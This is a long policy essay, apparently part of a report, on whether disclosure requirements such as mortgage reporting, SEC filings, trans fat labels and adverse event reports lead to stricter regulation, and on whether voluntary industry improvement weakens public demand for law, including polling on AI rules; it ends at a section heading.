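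Proxmire sponsored this law and the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which requires regulators to consider how well a bank serves its whole community, including poorer areas, when it asks to merge or open a branch. He told the Senate in June 1977 that the mortgage data had removed any doubt that redlining existed. The 1977 law therefore passes the timing and citation tests. The case for dependence is weaker, because campaigners had gathered local evidence of redlining before 1975 and the 1977 law contains no figure taken from the data. Proxmire's determination could also explain both laws.

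The mortgage data also led to more detailed reporting requirements. In 1988 the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used lenders' reports to show that they made about five times as many loans in white neighbourhoods as in black ones with similar incomes. The next year Congress made lenders report each applicant's race, sex and income and whether they had approved the loan. The first results, for 1990, showed that lenders refused about 34 per cent of black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans and about 14 per cent of white applicants.

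Lenders replied that the figures left out credit histories and debts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston tested this by asking local lenders for 38 more facts about each of some 3,000 applications. Alicia Munnell and colleagues reported in *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1996) that lenders had refused 28 per cent of black and Hispanic applicants and 10 per cent of white ones. The extra facts explained part of this gap, so the public data had exaggerated the effect of race, but about 8 percentage points remained. Some critics blamed errors in the data. Stephen Ross and John Yinger re-examined the study in *The Color of Credit* (2002) and found that errors did not explain the result, though differences between lenders' standards might explain part of it.

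Congress had already banned racial discrimination in lending in laws of 1968 and 1976, so the Boston study strengthened enforcement rather than leading to a ban. In 1994 ten federal agencies issued a joint statement on what they would treat as lending discrimination. In 1995 regulators rewrote the community reinvestment rules to grade large banks on the loans they made, which required detailed loan records.

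Data on loan prices came closer to shaping a new conduct rule. From 2004 lenders had to report how far the interest rate on an expensive loan exceeded the rate on government debt. Among people who borrowed to buy homes that year, about 32 per cent of black borrowers and 9 per cent of white borrowers took such loans. In 2008 the Federal Reserve forbade lenders to make expensive mortgages without considering whether the borrower could repay. It first proposed to define "expensive" by the same margin as the reporting rule, 3 percentage points for an ordinary mortgage, but later chose a different benchmark.

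This suggests that the reporting system influenced which loans the rule covered. But the wave of foreclosures in 2007 better explains why the Federal Reserve acted. The public data did not include credit scores or record whether lenders had checked borrowers' incomes, so they could not show which loans were unaffordable. North Carolina had also restricted high-cost home loans in 1999, five years before lenders had to report prices.

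### Disclosure that grew without a conduct rule

Other securities disclosures have grown for decades without producing much substantive law. In *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017), Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence found that the median length of American companies' annual reports rose from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000 between 1996 and 2013. New requirements on the fair value of assets, internal controls, and risks to the business explained almost all of the increase. The reports also became more repetitive and contained a smaller share of specific facts.

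Company reports still contained useful information. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen used software to compare each company's reports with its earlier ones. Shares in companies that changed the wording tended to do worse afterwards, yet investors barely reacted when the reports came out. Buying shares in companies that changed little of the wording and betting against those that changed a lot would have earned up to 1.88 per cent a month more than standard measures of risk predicted.

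Professional investors therefore seem to have missed changes that a computer could find, which makes it less likely that expert readers will make up for inattentive ones. Regulators could run the same software, but a changed paragraph about risk would only show them where to look. Each company describes risks in its own words, so regulators cannot add them up as easily as loans in a census tract.

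In 1992 the SEC required companies to publish clearer tables of executive pay, and in 2010 Congress told them to publish the ratio of the chief executive's pay to the median employee's. Congress has never set a general cap on executive pay. In 1993 it limited the tax deduction for each top executive's pay to $1 million, but it exempted pay linked to performance, and companies granted more share options.

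Congress has restricted narrower executive pay practices. In 2002, it banned most company loans to executives after the collapse of WorldCom, which had lent its chief executive about $400 million. In 2010, it ordered rules requiring companies to recover bonuses based on false accounts. Legislators could say what was wrong with these practices, whereas a pay ratio of 300 to 1 doesn't show what ratio would be acceptable.

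The SEC's climate disclosure rule, which would have made companies report climate-related information in their filings, failed before it produced any evidence. The SEC approved the rule in March 2024, and opponents challenged it in courts across the country (Huber and Pierce 2025, *SEC Responds to Eighth Circuit, Asking Eighth Circuit to Rule on Climate*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued, saying the rule would micromanage businesses. Congress had already required companies to report on mine safety and conflict minerals in such filings, but the SEC issued the climate rule under its general powers.

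The SEC suspended its 2024 climate disclosure rule during the lawsuit and, after the change of president, stopped defending it. In July 2025 it asked the appeals court to decide the case anyway. Mintz's *Eighth Circuit Orders SEC to Either Defend Climate Disclosure Regulation or Write* reports that the court refused in September and put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or defended it. According to Ballotpedia's *SEC moves to rescind 2024 climate disclosure rule*, the SEC sent a proposal to rescind the rule for White House review on 4 May 2026. The public had until 3 August to comment. One Stop ESG's *SEC Climate Rule Status Update* (2026) reported a week later that no court had decided whether the rule was lawful.

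The failure of the climate disclosure rule shows that opponents can fight a disclosure law as hard as one that regulates conduct directly, especially if they expect it to change how companies behave. It doesn't show that climate reports would have been useless to regulators, because no company ever had to file one under the rule.

### What the productive cases had in common

In the cases that led to stricter rules, someone with authority turned scattered records into a single account that legislators or regulators could use. Congress ordered the SEC to do this for the trusts. The SEC did it for the foreign payments without such an order, and Hills offered Proxmire an analysis a week after the senator introduced his bill. Mortgage records were comparable, which made the job easier, but a determined agency could manage without comparable records, as the SEC did with the foreign payments.

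The conduct also had a name that made the objection obvious, such as looting, bribery or redlining. The name made the conduct easier to ban, but it is harder to credit the data for the bans because campaigners and politicians had often objected to the conduct before anyone measured it.

In each case, investigators also had to look beyond the published reports. Examiners inspected the trusts' books, SEC lawyers obtained companies' internal files, and the Boston researchers asked lenders for credit histories. The published mortgage figures raised the suspicion of discrimination, but Munnell and colleagues needed private records to learn how much of the gap the lenders could explain.

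## Nutrition labels and trans fat: from a line on the label to removal from food

From January 2006, American food makers had to print the amount of trans fat on their packages, and from June 2018 they could no longer add its main source to most foods. The evidence that persuaded the FDA did not come from the label, although this sequence is why trans fat is often cited as a case in which a label led to a ban.

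Manufacturers can turn liquid vegetable oil into a more solid fat by adding hydrogen. If they stop the process partway, some of the fat molecules take on a straighter shape that chemists call trans. The resulting partially hydrogenated oil melts at a higher temperature and keeps longer, so companies have used it widely since the 1940s in margarine, shortening and baked goods. Trans fat typically makes up 25 to 45 per cent of the oil. Milk and beef also contain small amounts of natural trans fat, which the American ban does not cover.

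Strong evidence of harm appeared in the early 1990s. Mensink and Katan in 1990, and Zock and Katan in 1992, fed healthy adults diets that differed only in the type of fat that supplied some of the calories. Trans fat raised LDL cholesterol, which contributes to clogged arteries, and lowered HDL cholesterol, which is associated with a lower risk of heart disease. Studies that followed people for years found a similar pattern. According to FDA's *Final Determination Regarding Partially Hydrogenated Oils* (2015), a 2009 analysis combined the major studies, which included almost 140,000 people and 5,000 cases of heart disease. Each additional 2 per cent of calories from trans fat, in place of carbohydrate, was associated with a 23 per cent higher risk of heart disease.

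### A label that could print zero

When the FDA wrote its rules for compulsory nutrition labels in 1993, it left out trans fat because scientists disagreed about its effects. In 1994 the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, petitioned the agency to include it. CSPI argued that the figure for saturated fat understated how much unhealthy fat a food contained. The FDA proposed a rule in 1999, and in 2001 the White House office that reviews regulations urged the agency to give the proposal higher priority.

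The final rule, FDA's *Food Labeling* (2003), dropped a proposed footnote advising people to keep their intake of trans fat "as low as possible". It also left out the percentage of a daily limit that appears beside saturated fat, because scientists had not set a limit for trans fat. Without either, shoppers could not tell from the label whether an amount such as 2 g was a lot.

If a serving contained less than 0.5 g of trans fat, the maker could print zero. Some commenters asked for figures to the nearest tenth of a gram, and one noted that Canada used that limit. The FDA refused, partly because some laboratories used infrared tests that could not measure such small amounts. The agency also wanted to match the half-gram steps it already used for total and saturated fat.

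Small amounts of trans fat add up. Suppose someone has two servings of coffee creamer, two of crackers, one of frosting and one of popcorn in a day. Each serving contains 0.4 g of trans fat, which the label shows as zero, but the six servings contain 2.4 g. At nine calories a gram, that is 21.6 calories, or about 1.1 per cent of a 2,000-calorie diet. If the 2009 analysis is right and the risk rises steadily with intake, eating this way every day would raise the risk of heart disease by about 12 per cent.

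Zeros like these were common. In *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012*, Clapp, Curtis, Middleton and colleagues (2014) examined 4,340 top-selling products and found the oils in 9 per cent of them. Of those, 84 per cent were labelled as containing 0 g of trans fat. The ingredient list was a better guide to trans fat, as Mayne (2015), then head of the FDA's food safety centre, told shoppers in *Protecting Consumers From Trans Fat*.

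### How far trans fat fell

The FDA had predicted that the label would reduce average trans fat intake by only about 0.04 per cent of calories, or less than a tenth of a gram a day. Even so, FDA (2003) forecast that it would prevent 600 to 1,200 cases of heart disease and 250 to 500 deaths a year.

Intake appears to have fallen much further. In 2003 the FDA estimated that adults ate 4.6 g of trans fat a day from partially hydrogenated oils. Its *Tentative Determination Regarding Partially Hydrogenated Oils* (2013) put the 2012 average at 1.0 g, which is 78 per cent lower. As a share of calories, the fall was more than thirty-five times the forecast.

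However, some of this fall had already happened by 2003. The earlier figure of 4.6 g came from a 1994 to 1996 diet survey and a 1995 database of food contents. By 2003 the FDA accepted that about 15 per cent of margarines already had less than half a gram of trans fat per serving, but it did not adjust the figure. The later figure also includes children aged two and over, though the agency thought this made little difference.

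Blood tests provide a check that doesn't depend on what people remember eating. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) measured four major trans fats in the blood of white American adults and found that levels fell by an average of 58 per cent between 2000 and 2009. Blood also contains natural trans fat from milk and meat, so it is not surprising that levels fell by less than 78 per cent. But the measurements began before the labelling rule, and its effect cannot be separated from the effects of publicity and local bans.

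Product surveys connect the decline more directly to manufacturers. In *Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods From 2007 Through 2011* (2013), Otite, Jacobson, Dahmubed and colleagues followed products that contained at least half a gram of trans fat per serving in 2007. By 2011 the average amount had fallen by about half, mostly because companies had got products below the half-gram threshold, but the decline had slowed. Labels could list amounts below that threshold as zero, which hid small amounts from shoppers but also gave manufacturers a reason to reduce trans fat.

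Companies had little reason to cut trans fat further once they could list it as zero on the label, and some never cut it that far. In 2012 shoppers still had few or no low-trans choices among ready-to-use frostings and stick margarines. Someone who always chose the products with the most trans fat would have eaten 2.1 g of it a day, about twice the average.

### From the label to removal

American law requires companies to get FDA approval for a food additive, but it exempts ingredients that qualified experts generally recognise as safe. A company may decide for itself that an ingredient qualifies. Food makers had done this for the most common partially hydrogenated oils, relying on the oils' use before 1958. The exemption ends if experts no longer agree that an ingredient is safe.

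CSPI asked the FDA to end the exemption in 2004. In 2009 Fred Kummerow, a biochemist who had studied trans fat for decades, petitioned for a ban, and in August 2013 he sued the agency for failing to answer. That November the FDA tentatively decided that the oils no longer qualified for the exemption. It received more than 6,000 comments, including over 4,500 form letters, and made the decision final in June 2015.

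Manufacturers had until June 2018 to stop adding the oils to most foods, and until June 2019 for a few limited uses. FDA's *Trans Fat* gives 1 January 2021 as the final compliance date, which allowed time for products already made to be sold. In 2023 the agency removed the last provisions in its older rules that allowed the oils in foods such as peanut butter, canned tuna and bread.

### The evidence behind the decision

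The FDA based its determination on feeding trials, long-term studies and expert panels. By 2010 one analysis combined 23 feeding trials, up from five in a similar analysis from 1995. The agency had also used product labels to estimate how much trans fat people ate, partly to see what the labelling rule had achieved, but it wrote, "Our determination did not rely on the intake assessment."

Opponents even used the fall in intake as an argument. Some commenters said the oils were safe at current levels because Americans already ate less trans fat than the maximum experts recommended. Others said no one had shown harm when trans fat supplied less than 1 per cent of calories. The agency replied that LDL cholesterol rose in proportion to the amount of trans fat eaten, that one trial had tested a dose of only 0.4 per cent of calories, and that no one had identified a safe threshold.

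The difficulty of replacing the oils could affect only the deadline, because the law did not let the FDA keep the exemption on the grounds that companies depended on them. Commenters proposed deadlines ranging from immediately to more than ten years. Some said the oil industry needed at least three years to produce enough substitutes, because farmers had to plant the crops about 18 months ahead. Bakers had particular trouble replacing solid shortening. The agency chose three years, based partly on "the changes we have already seen in the market".

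Those changes also helped to answer the concern that removing trans fat would do less good if companies replaced it with saturated fat. The FDA calculated the effect of eight substitutes, including butter and lard, and concluded that people would still benefit. It could also point out that manufacturers had removed trans fat over the previous decade without large increases in saturated fat.

Manufacturers' earlier work probably also made the ban cheaper. A ban in 2003 would have required companies to change many more products and find more substitutes. In 2013 the agency estimated that removing the remaining oils would cost $12 billion to $14 billion over twenty years. By 2015 it had lowered that estimate to $6.2 billion and put the benefits at $140 billion, with a range of $11 billion to $440 billion. The lower cost made the ban easier to carry out, but it did not give the agency a legal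 reason to impose it, because cost was not part of the legal test.

The label passes the timing test if the ban is dated from the FDA's 2013 proposal, nearly eight years after labeling became compulsory. But CSPI had asked for a ban before companies had to list trans fat on their labels. The citation test gives a mixed result because the FDA discussed the label data at length but said it did not base its decision on them. The decision to remove the oils did not depend on the label, although the three-year deadline depended partly on changes that followed labeling.

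### Denmark and New York

Denmark removed trans fat without first requiring a label. In 2003 it limited industrial trans fat to 2 per cent of the fats and oils in processed food, and the FDA later reported that the limit had nearly eliminated trans fat from the Danish diet. Danish margarine makers had already made large voluntary cuts in the 1990s. The European Union, which had never required trans fat on nutrition labels either, applied a similar limit from April 2021, three months after the last American compliance date. Both cases suggest that the health evidence was enough to support a ban.

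Canada's approach was closer to the American one. It required labels, set voluntary targets in 2007 and published test results for individual products. Many manufacturers met the targets, but officials found that makers of baked goods and desserts had difficulty. Canada banned partially hydrogenated oils in 2018.

New York City acted on restaurants, which the federal label did not cover. About half of them used artificial trans fat in 2005, and a voluntary campaign by the city made little difference. The city then banned the fat in stages from 2007, and by 2008 an estimated 98 per cent of restaurants were not using it.

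The New York ban did depend on the federal label in one respect, because the city counted an ingredient as free of artificial trans fat if its label showed less than 0.5 g per serving. Restaurant owners and inspectors could easily check a tub of shortening by reading its label, but the ban also had the same loophole as the federal labeling rule.

Other New York counties adopted similar bans at different times, so researchers could compare counties with and without them. *Trans Fat and Cardiovascular Disease Mortality* (Restrepo and Rieger, 2016) estimated that the bans reduced deaths from cardiovascular disease by 4.5 per cent. *Hospital Admissions for Myocardial Infarction and Stroke Before and After the Trans-Fatty Acid Restrictions in New York* (Brandt, Myerson, Perraillon and colleagues, 2017) found that admissions for heart attack and stroke fell by an additional 6.2 per cent after three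 or more years. Packaged food in all these counties carried the same federal label, so the differences suggest that the bans had health benefits that the label alone had not achieved.

The true effect may be smaller. For heart attacks alone, Brandt and colleagues found a 7.8 per cent fall. The FDA, using a different method, estimated that replacing all the remaining industrial trans fat in the country would reduce heart disease by at most 6 per cent. Americans ate more trans fat when the local bans began than in 2012, which could explain some of the gap. But New York City was also discouraging smoking and promoting healthier food, and the researchers could not fully separate the effects of those efforts from the effect of the ban.

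### Did the label delay the ban?

A critic of disclosure could argue that the label let the FDA put off a ban for a decade. If the agency had tentatively accepted CSPI's petition in 2005 and then taken as long as it later did to reach the main deadline, most uses of the oils would have ended around 2010 instead of 2018. The CDC estimated that removing the remaining oils could prevent 3,000 to 7,000 deaths a year. Over eight years, that would be 24,000 to 56,000 deaths. This is only a rough estimate of the deaths a delay might have caused, because it assumes that the benefit would have been the same every year and that companies could have met the earlier deadline.

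Some evidence supports the critic's view. FDA's *Direct Final Rule to Revoke Use of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in Foods* describes the 2014 response of the Grocery Manufacturers Association, a trade group, to the proposed ban. The association cited the voluntary changes that had followed the label and argued for a limit on trans fat in each product instead of a ban on the oils. This fits the theory of crowding out, in which voluntary improvement weakens the case for a stronger law.

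But the FDA was slow even before the label existed. It took nine years to issue a final rule in response to CSPI's 1994 petition for a label, and nine more to issue a tentative decision on the 2004 petition. The European Union, which did not require a trans fat label, did not limit trans fat until 2021. These comparisons make it unlikely that the label alone caused a ten-year delay.

The label more likely brought forward much of the health benefit and made the eventual ban easier for companies to accept. But labelling alone could not have protected everyone. In its analysis of the 2023 rule, the FDA considered a publicity campaign to persuade people to check labels for the remaining oils. Even if the campaign raised the share of at-risk people who read labels from 20 to 60 per cent, 6.5 million of them would still not read them.

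The campaign would also cost more than the FDA estimated. The agency valued the readers' time at $6.1 million a year, assuming that 9.77 million people each spent one minute a week. That comes to about 163,000 hours a week, but the agency counted those hours as the total for a year. Over 52 weeks, the time would be worth about $317 million, compared with $24.5 million a year for the rule.

### Why other food labels have done less

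Trans fat is an unusually successful example of what Craswell calls dynamic disclosure, in which sellers improve the product. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin, Shulkin and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies from 11 countries. Labelling was associated with a 64 per cent fall in the artificial trans fat in products, but only a 9 per cent fall in sodium. The meta-analysis found no significant change in products' calories or saturated fat. The trans fat result came from only three studies, so its exact size is uncertain.

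Shangguan and colleagues also found that labels reduced the calories people consumed by 6.6 per cent. In a more recent Cochrane review, *Calorie (Energy) Labelling for Changing Selection and Consumption of Food or Alcohol*, Clarke, Pechey, Shemilt and colleagues (2025) estimated that calorie labels reduce the calories people select by only 1.8 per cent, or about 11 calories for a 600-calorie meal.

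Manufacturers could remove trans fat more easily than salt or calories because it came mainly from one kind of ingredient, and shoppers could seldom taste the difference if a company found a good substitute. The company could then advertise "0 g trans fat". A restaurant that cuts calories has less to advertise, since it can't sell a meal with none, and removing 50 from an 800-calorie burger is a small change.

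## Whether voluntary improvement weakens the demand for law

When disclosure leads firms to improve, the improvement can help or hinder a later law. It can show that a rule is affordable and divide the industry between firms that already meet the standard and firms that don't. It can also satisfy the public and end the campaign for a law. There were signs of both effects with trans fat. Reformulation made the ban cheaper, but the food industry's trade group also cited it as a reason for a milder rule.

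### How much improvement is enough to stop a law

Voluntary improvement can prevent a law even if nobody overestimates what it achieved. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compares a campaign for a law to a company entering a market. An established company usually deters a competitor by making entry less profitable, for example by building a larger factory than it needs. Citizens organise for a law only if they expect to gain more than they spend, so firms can deter them by voluntarily providing part of what the law would require. This makes the citizens better off and leaves them less to gain from winning.

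Suppose a law would be worth 100 to citizens and organising for it would cost them 60. If firms do nothing, citizens campaign because they gain 100 − 60 = 40. If firms voluntarily deliver 45, the law would add only 55, which is less than the cost of organising, so citizens don't campaign and no law passes. Any voluntary improvement worth more than 40 would prevent the law.

Citizens are slightly better off in this example, because they get 45 for nothing instead of 40 after paying for a campaign. Firms are better off too if the improvement costs them less than the law would. But the 45 is a total for all citizens. People who live beside the one factory that didn't improve may get almost none of it, and they probably can't pay for a campaign on their own.

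A disclosure law can change this calculation by giving campaigners evidence they would otherwise have to gather. If it cuts the cost of organising from 60 to 30, firms must deliver improvements worth more than 70 to prevent a stricter rule. The same disclosure law could therefore lead some industries to improve more voluntarily and others to accept a stricter rule because that is cheaper.

Firms also need to believe that a law is possible. If a campaign costing 60 had only an even chance of success, its expected benefit would be 50 and nobody would organise it. Firms would then have no reason to improve in order to prevent a law.

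The example treats the industry as a single firm. In practice, each company would prefer its competitors to pay for the improvement that prevents the law. Companies could also reverse a voluntary improvement once the campaign has ended, which is usually easier than repealing a law. Restarting the campaign might then cost another 60.

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory on toxic releases in US states. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation and found that a greater threat led firms to cut their releases. However, conservationists can also put pressure on firms through the press, and states with many of them may enforce existing laws more strictly. Lyon notes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that pollution may be a sign of waste, so firms may also cut it voluntarily to save money. That alone wouldn't explain why firms cut more where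 conservation groups had more members.

The result supports the claim that firms respond to the threat of a law by cutting releases. It doesn't show that those cuts prevented a law, which would require evidence that campaigns ended or bills failed because releases had fallen.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a later model that adds boycotts and follows events over time. In that model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. If no regulator is active, firms improve to prevent or end a boycott, which benefits activists and harms firms. A company that improves voluntarily is therefore not always trying to avoid a law.

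### Experiments on support for regulation

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether news of voluntary improvement makes people less interested in a law. They ran experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials, and the environmental group Audubon helped with the study of activists. They asked about six environmental issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink, and described voluntary programmes in which companies restrained their own behaviour.

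Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The results for activists and officials are particularly important because a campaign can survive losing casual supporters more easily than losing its organisers.

*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023) describes a replication of the test of industry-wide programmes, in which each participant answered under more than one condition. The replication found a much smaller effect than the original test. There was no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100, and the result was only marginally significant. If many people miss the information in an experiment designed to present it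 to them, even more will probably miss it in the news.

The same researchers also studied neonicotinoids, a group of pesticides. Participants who heard about voluntary efforts tended to believe that the problem was already being fixed. This belief was associated with lower support for regulation, but another of their reactions was associated with higher support. The researchers concluded that companies' voluntary efforts were unlikely to meaningfully affect public support for regulation.

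*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) describes two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free egg production. Announcements that companies had changed their practices could even increase support for a law requiring the change, although the effect depended on people's political views. One possible reason for the increase is that people learn from an announcement that there is a problem to solve.

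Swiss research suggests that voluntary improvement weakens demand for law more when people believe the companies. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports an experiment with 1,564 people, designed around a national referendum on how Swiss firms behave in other countries. About 60 per cent initially supported state intervention. Voluntary initiatives lowered that support, but only credible ones lowered it substantially. In another experiment, with 2,112 Swiss voters, Dennis Kolcava found that accusing firms of greenwashing (exaggerating their environmental record) made people think self-regulation was less effective.

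### A mild policy and a carbon tax

A disclosure law is a mild measure, so it could reduce support for a stricter rule even before any firm improves. The closest evidence comes from six experiments that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published in 2019. The stronger policy in most of them was a carbon tax. The milder one was a nudge, which steers people without forcing them. This nudge enrolled households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out.

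The researchers asked some participants only about the tax. Others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge. In three of the experiments, the researchers varied which policy people considered first. They also tested a larger social security tax alongside a plan that enrolled workers in retirement savings.

| Participants and stronger policy | Support without a nudge, or before considering it | Support with a nudge available, or after considering it |
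|---|---|---|
| 201 people, carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| People in a group of 802, carbon tax with its costs emphasised, energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Others in the same group, same tax, retirement nudge | 44% | 44% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school, carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
| 320 graduates of the same school, larger social security tax | 64% | 54% |

The retirement nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The energy nudge lowered support because it dealt with the same problem as the tax. The results for the policy school graduates are striking because just over half of them had held a job in which they influenced public policy. However, the fall in these graduates' support for the social security tax could plausibly have been due to chance.

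The researchers could also remove the effect with either of two explanations. In the final experiment, 70 per cent of people supported the tax when they considered it first and 60 per cent when they considered the nudge first. Support for the tax was 72 per cent when the researchers explained that the nudge would do little to reduce total emissions, and 73 per cent when they instead pointed out that the revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes. Neither explanation reduced support for the nudge.

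Participants had generally rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, which may explain why the correction worked. A disclosure law can provide a similar correction if it keeps publishing the harm that remains after firms improve. A register does this by reporting the remaining tonnes of pollution, but a label that rounds a small amount down to zero hides the remaining harm.

### Public opinion on AI rules

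In an experiment reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. This suggests good news about AI can reduce demand for rules, but the messages were about the technology's effects, not safety improvements by its developers.

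*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between possible sets of AI rules. On average, they preferred government authority to private authority, and safety to innovation. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, while Indians and South Africans had no significant preference.

American polls show the same pattern as the seven-country average. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 per cent. Support for banning local data centres was 57 per cent but fell to 38 per cent when the poll offered standards as an alternative. This drop resembles the carbon tax result, although here the alternative could itself be a substantive rule. The institute is an advocacy group, and the wording of its questions may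 have affected the answers.

Americans also seem suspicious of AI companies' motives. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43 per cent of adults thought that AI regulations proposed by the industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and 33 per cent were unsure. If the Swiss finding about credibility also applies to AI, voluntary safety pledges may do little to reduce public support for a law. The pledges could still influence legislators, who hear from companies more often than most voters do.

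### Why a firm that has improved may want a rule

A company that has already paid to improve may want the law to make its competitors pay as well. Suppose a paint maker switches to a safer solvent that adds $5 to the cost of each tin. If customers will pay only $3 more for the safer paint, the company earns $2 less per tin than its competitors. A rule requiring everyone to use the safer solvent would remove that disadvantage.

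If customers will pay $8 more, the company earns an extra $3 a tin because its competitors haven't switched. A rule would take away that advantage, so the company might oppose it. Firms that have improved are therefore more likely to support a rule when customers won't pay enough extra to cover the improvement's continuing cost.

The type of cost matters too. If the company had bought a new machine instead of a more expensive solvent, it couldn't recover the money whether or not the rule passed. The rule would cost it nothing more, while its competitors would have to buy their own machines.

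Dana and Nadler mention that some firms may improve partly to bring about tougher regulation and raise their competitors' costs. S.C. Johnson could have gained in this way from the ban on CFCs, and the larger supplement makers that helped the FDA hoped for a similar result. Kolcava and Bernauer (2021), in *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?*, describe a process of "ratcheting-up", in which a few firms move first and the government then sets a minimum standard for those that have fallen behind.

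A company that shows it can comply easily takes a risk, because regulators may respond by demanding more from it. A company that wants its competitors to match its own practices has a reason to support a law requiring those practices, but not one that goes further. OpenAI's change of position on SB 53 may reflect this interest, but a company's support for a law that requires little more than the company already does is weak evidence that it would support a stricter one.

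### Telling the two effects apart

Survey experiments can't show how a legislature will respond. Participants can support or reject a tax without spending anything, whereas the theory of Maxwell and colleagues depends on the cost of organising. Voluntary improvement could end a campaign without changing public opinion if the organisers decide to spend their money on another problem. It could also lower public support without stopping a bill. In the carbon tax experiments, 59 per cent of the policy school graduates still supported the tax after considering the nudge, which would be enough to win a vote among them.

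Most laws take years to pass, but experiments measure opinion minutes after people read about a policy. Over those years, campaigners can point out what the voluntary measure failed to achieve, and opponents can keep saying that the problem is solved. Even the officials Malhotra and colleagues studied were not casting binding votes or answering to party leaders and donors.

One way to separate the two effects is to look at how improvement is spread across an industry. Suppose two states each have ten paint factories of equal size. In the first, every factory voluntarily cuts its emissions by 40 per cent. In the second, five factories cut theirs by 80 per cent and the other five do nothing. Total emissions fall by 40 per cent in both states. If Malhotra and colleagues are right about industry-wide programmes, the first state is less likely to pass a law. In the second, the owners of the five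 factories that improved might want a law to bind their competitors, and disclosure has shown which five did not improve.

If the second state passed a law, that would not show whether the clean companies' improvement had helped it pass, because the five dirty factories are also a good reason for a law. Lobbying records would help answer that question. If the clean companies testified for the bill, they probably helped it pass, especially if they had opposed similar bills before they improved. If they told legislators that their cuts made a law unnecessary, their improvement worked against the bill, even if it passed.

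Voluntary improvement probably weakened the demand for a law in the first state if the campaign's organisers dropped their bill soon after the factories announced their cuts, while similar groups continued in states where factories had not improved. If emissions rose again after the bill died, that would suggest the companies had cut them to avoid a law.

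## Whether firms' own reports of harm are good enough to regulate on

American makers of drugs, vaccines and medical devices have reported injuries to the government for decades, and developers of automated driving systems have had to report crashes since 2021. Regulators have acted on both kinds of report, though more often by using existing powers than by writing new rules.

### How the reports reach the authorities

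An adverse event report describes harm to a patient but need not prove that the product caused it. When a drug maker learns of a reaction that is serious and missing from the drug's label, it has 15 days to tell the FDA. It sends less urgent reports in batches. Doctors and patients may report to the company or directly to the FDA, but federal law doesn't require them to. The FDA therefore gets most reports from manufacturers, although many began with a doctor or patient who contacted the company.

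Vaccine reports go to a separate system, VAERS, which the FDA and the CDC run together. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, and doctors and nurses must report certain listed events. Device makers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have contributed to, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes must report such deaths to the FDA and the maker, and such injuries to the maker.

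According to *Five years of safety profile of bevacizumab*, a study of a cancer drug, the FDA's clinical reviewers assess drug reports and may follow up a possible problem in other databases, such as Sentinel, a large collection of electronic health data. The agency can then change the label, restrict the drug's use, warn the public or, in rare cases, remove the drug from the market.

### Finding a signal

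A signal is information suggesting that a product may cause a particular harm. A reviewer may notice one in a handful of unusual cases. Analysts also search the whole database with disproportionality methods, which check whether a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of all the others. Suppose a database holds these reports:

| | Liver failure | Other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
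| Drug A | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 4 per cent of the reports on Drug A and 1 per cent of the rest, so the proportional reporting ratio is 4. At the other drugs' rate, Drug A would have about 10 reports of liver failure instead of 40. A similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, is (40 × 198,000) ÷ (960 × 2,000), or about 4.1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3.0 to 5.7. Analysts commonly treat a lower limit above 1 as a signal, so the result for Drug A would count as one.

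Neither ratio shows how dangerous the drug is. The database doesn't record how many people took Drug A, and forty reports would mean one case per 250 users if 10,000 people took it, but one per 100,000 if four million did. The database also doesn't show how many users would have had liver failure anyway, or how many cases nobody reported.

Reports about a different drug can hide the signal. If publicity about Drug B brings in 8,000 more reports of liver failure, liver failure's share of reports for drugs other than Drug A rises to 10,000 ÷ 208,000, or 4.8 per cent. Drug A's ratio then falls to about 0.8, although nothing about Drug A has changed.

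These methods also find far more signals than regulators could act on. *Integrated pharmacovigilance of fentanyl* reports 396 signals for that painkiller in the FDA's data and 95 in Japan's. The most frequent signals in the FDA's data included drug abuse, incorrect use and problems with product quality. Martínez-Cadena and Garza-Villafuerte (2026), in *Quarterly persistence as a signal prioritization framework in FAERS*, suggest prioritizing signals that persist from one quarter to the next.

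### How often reports lead to action

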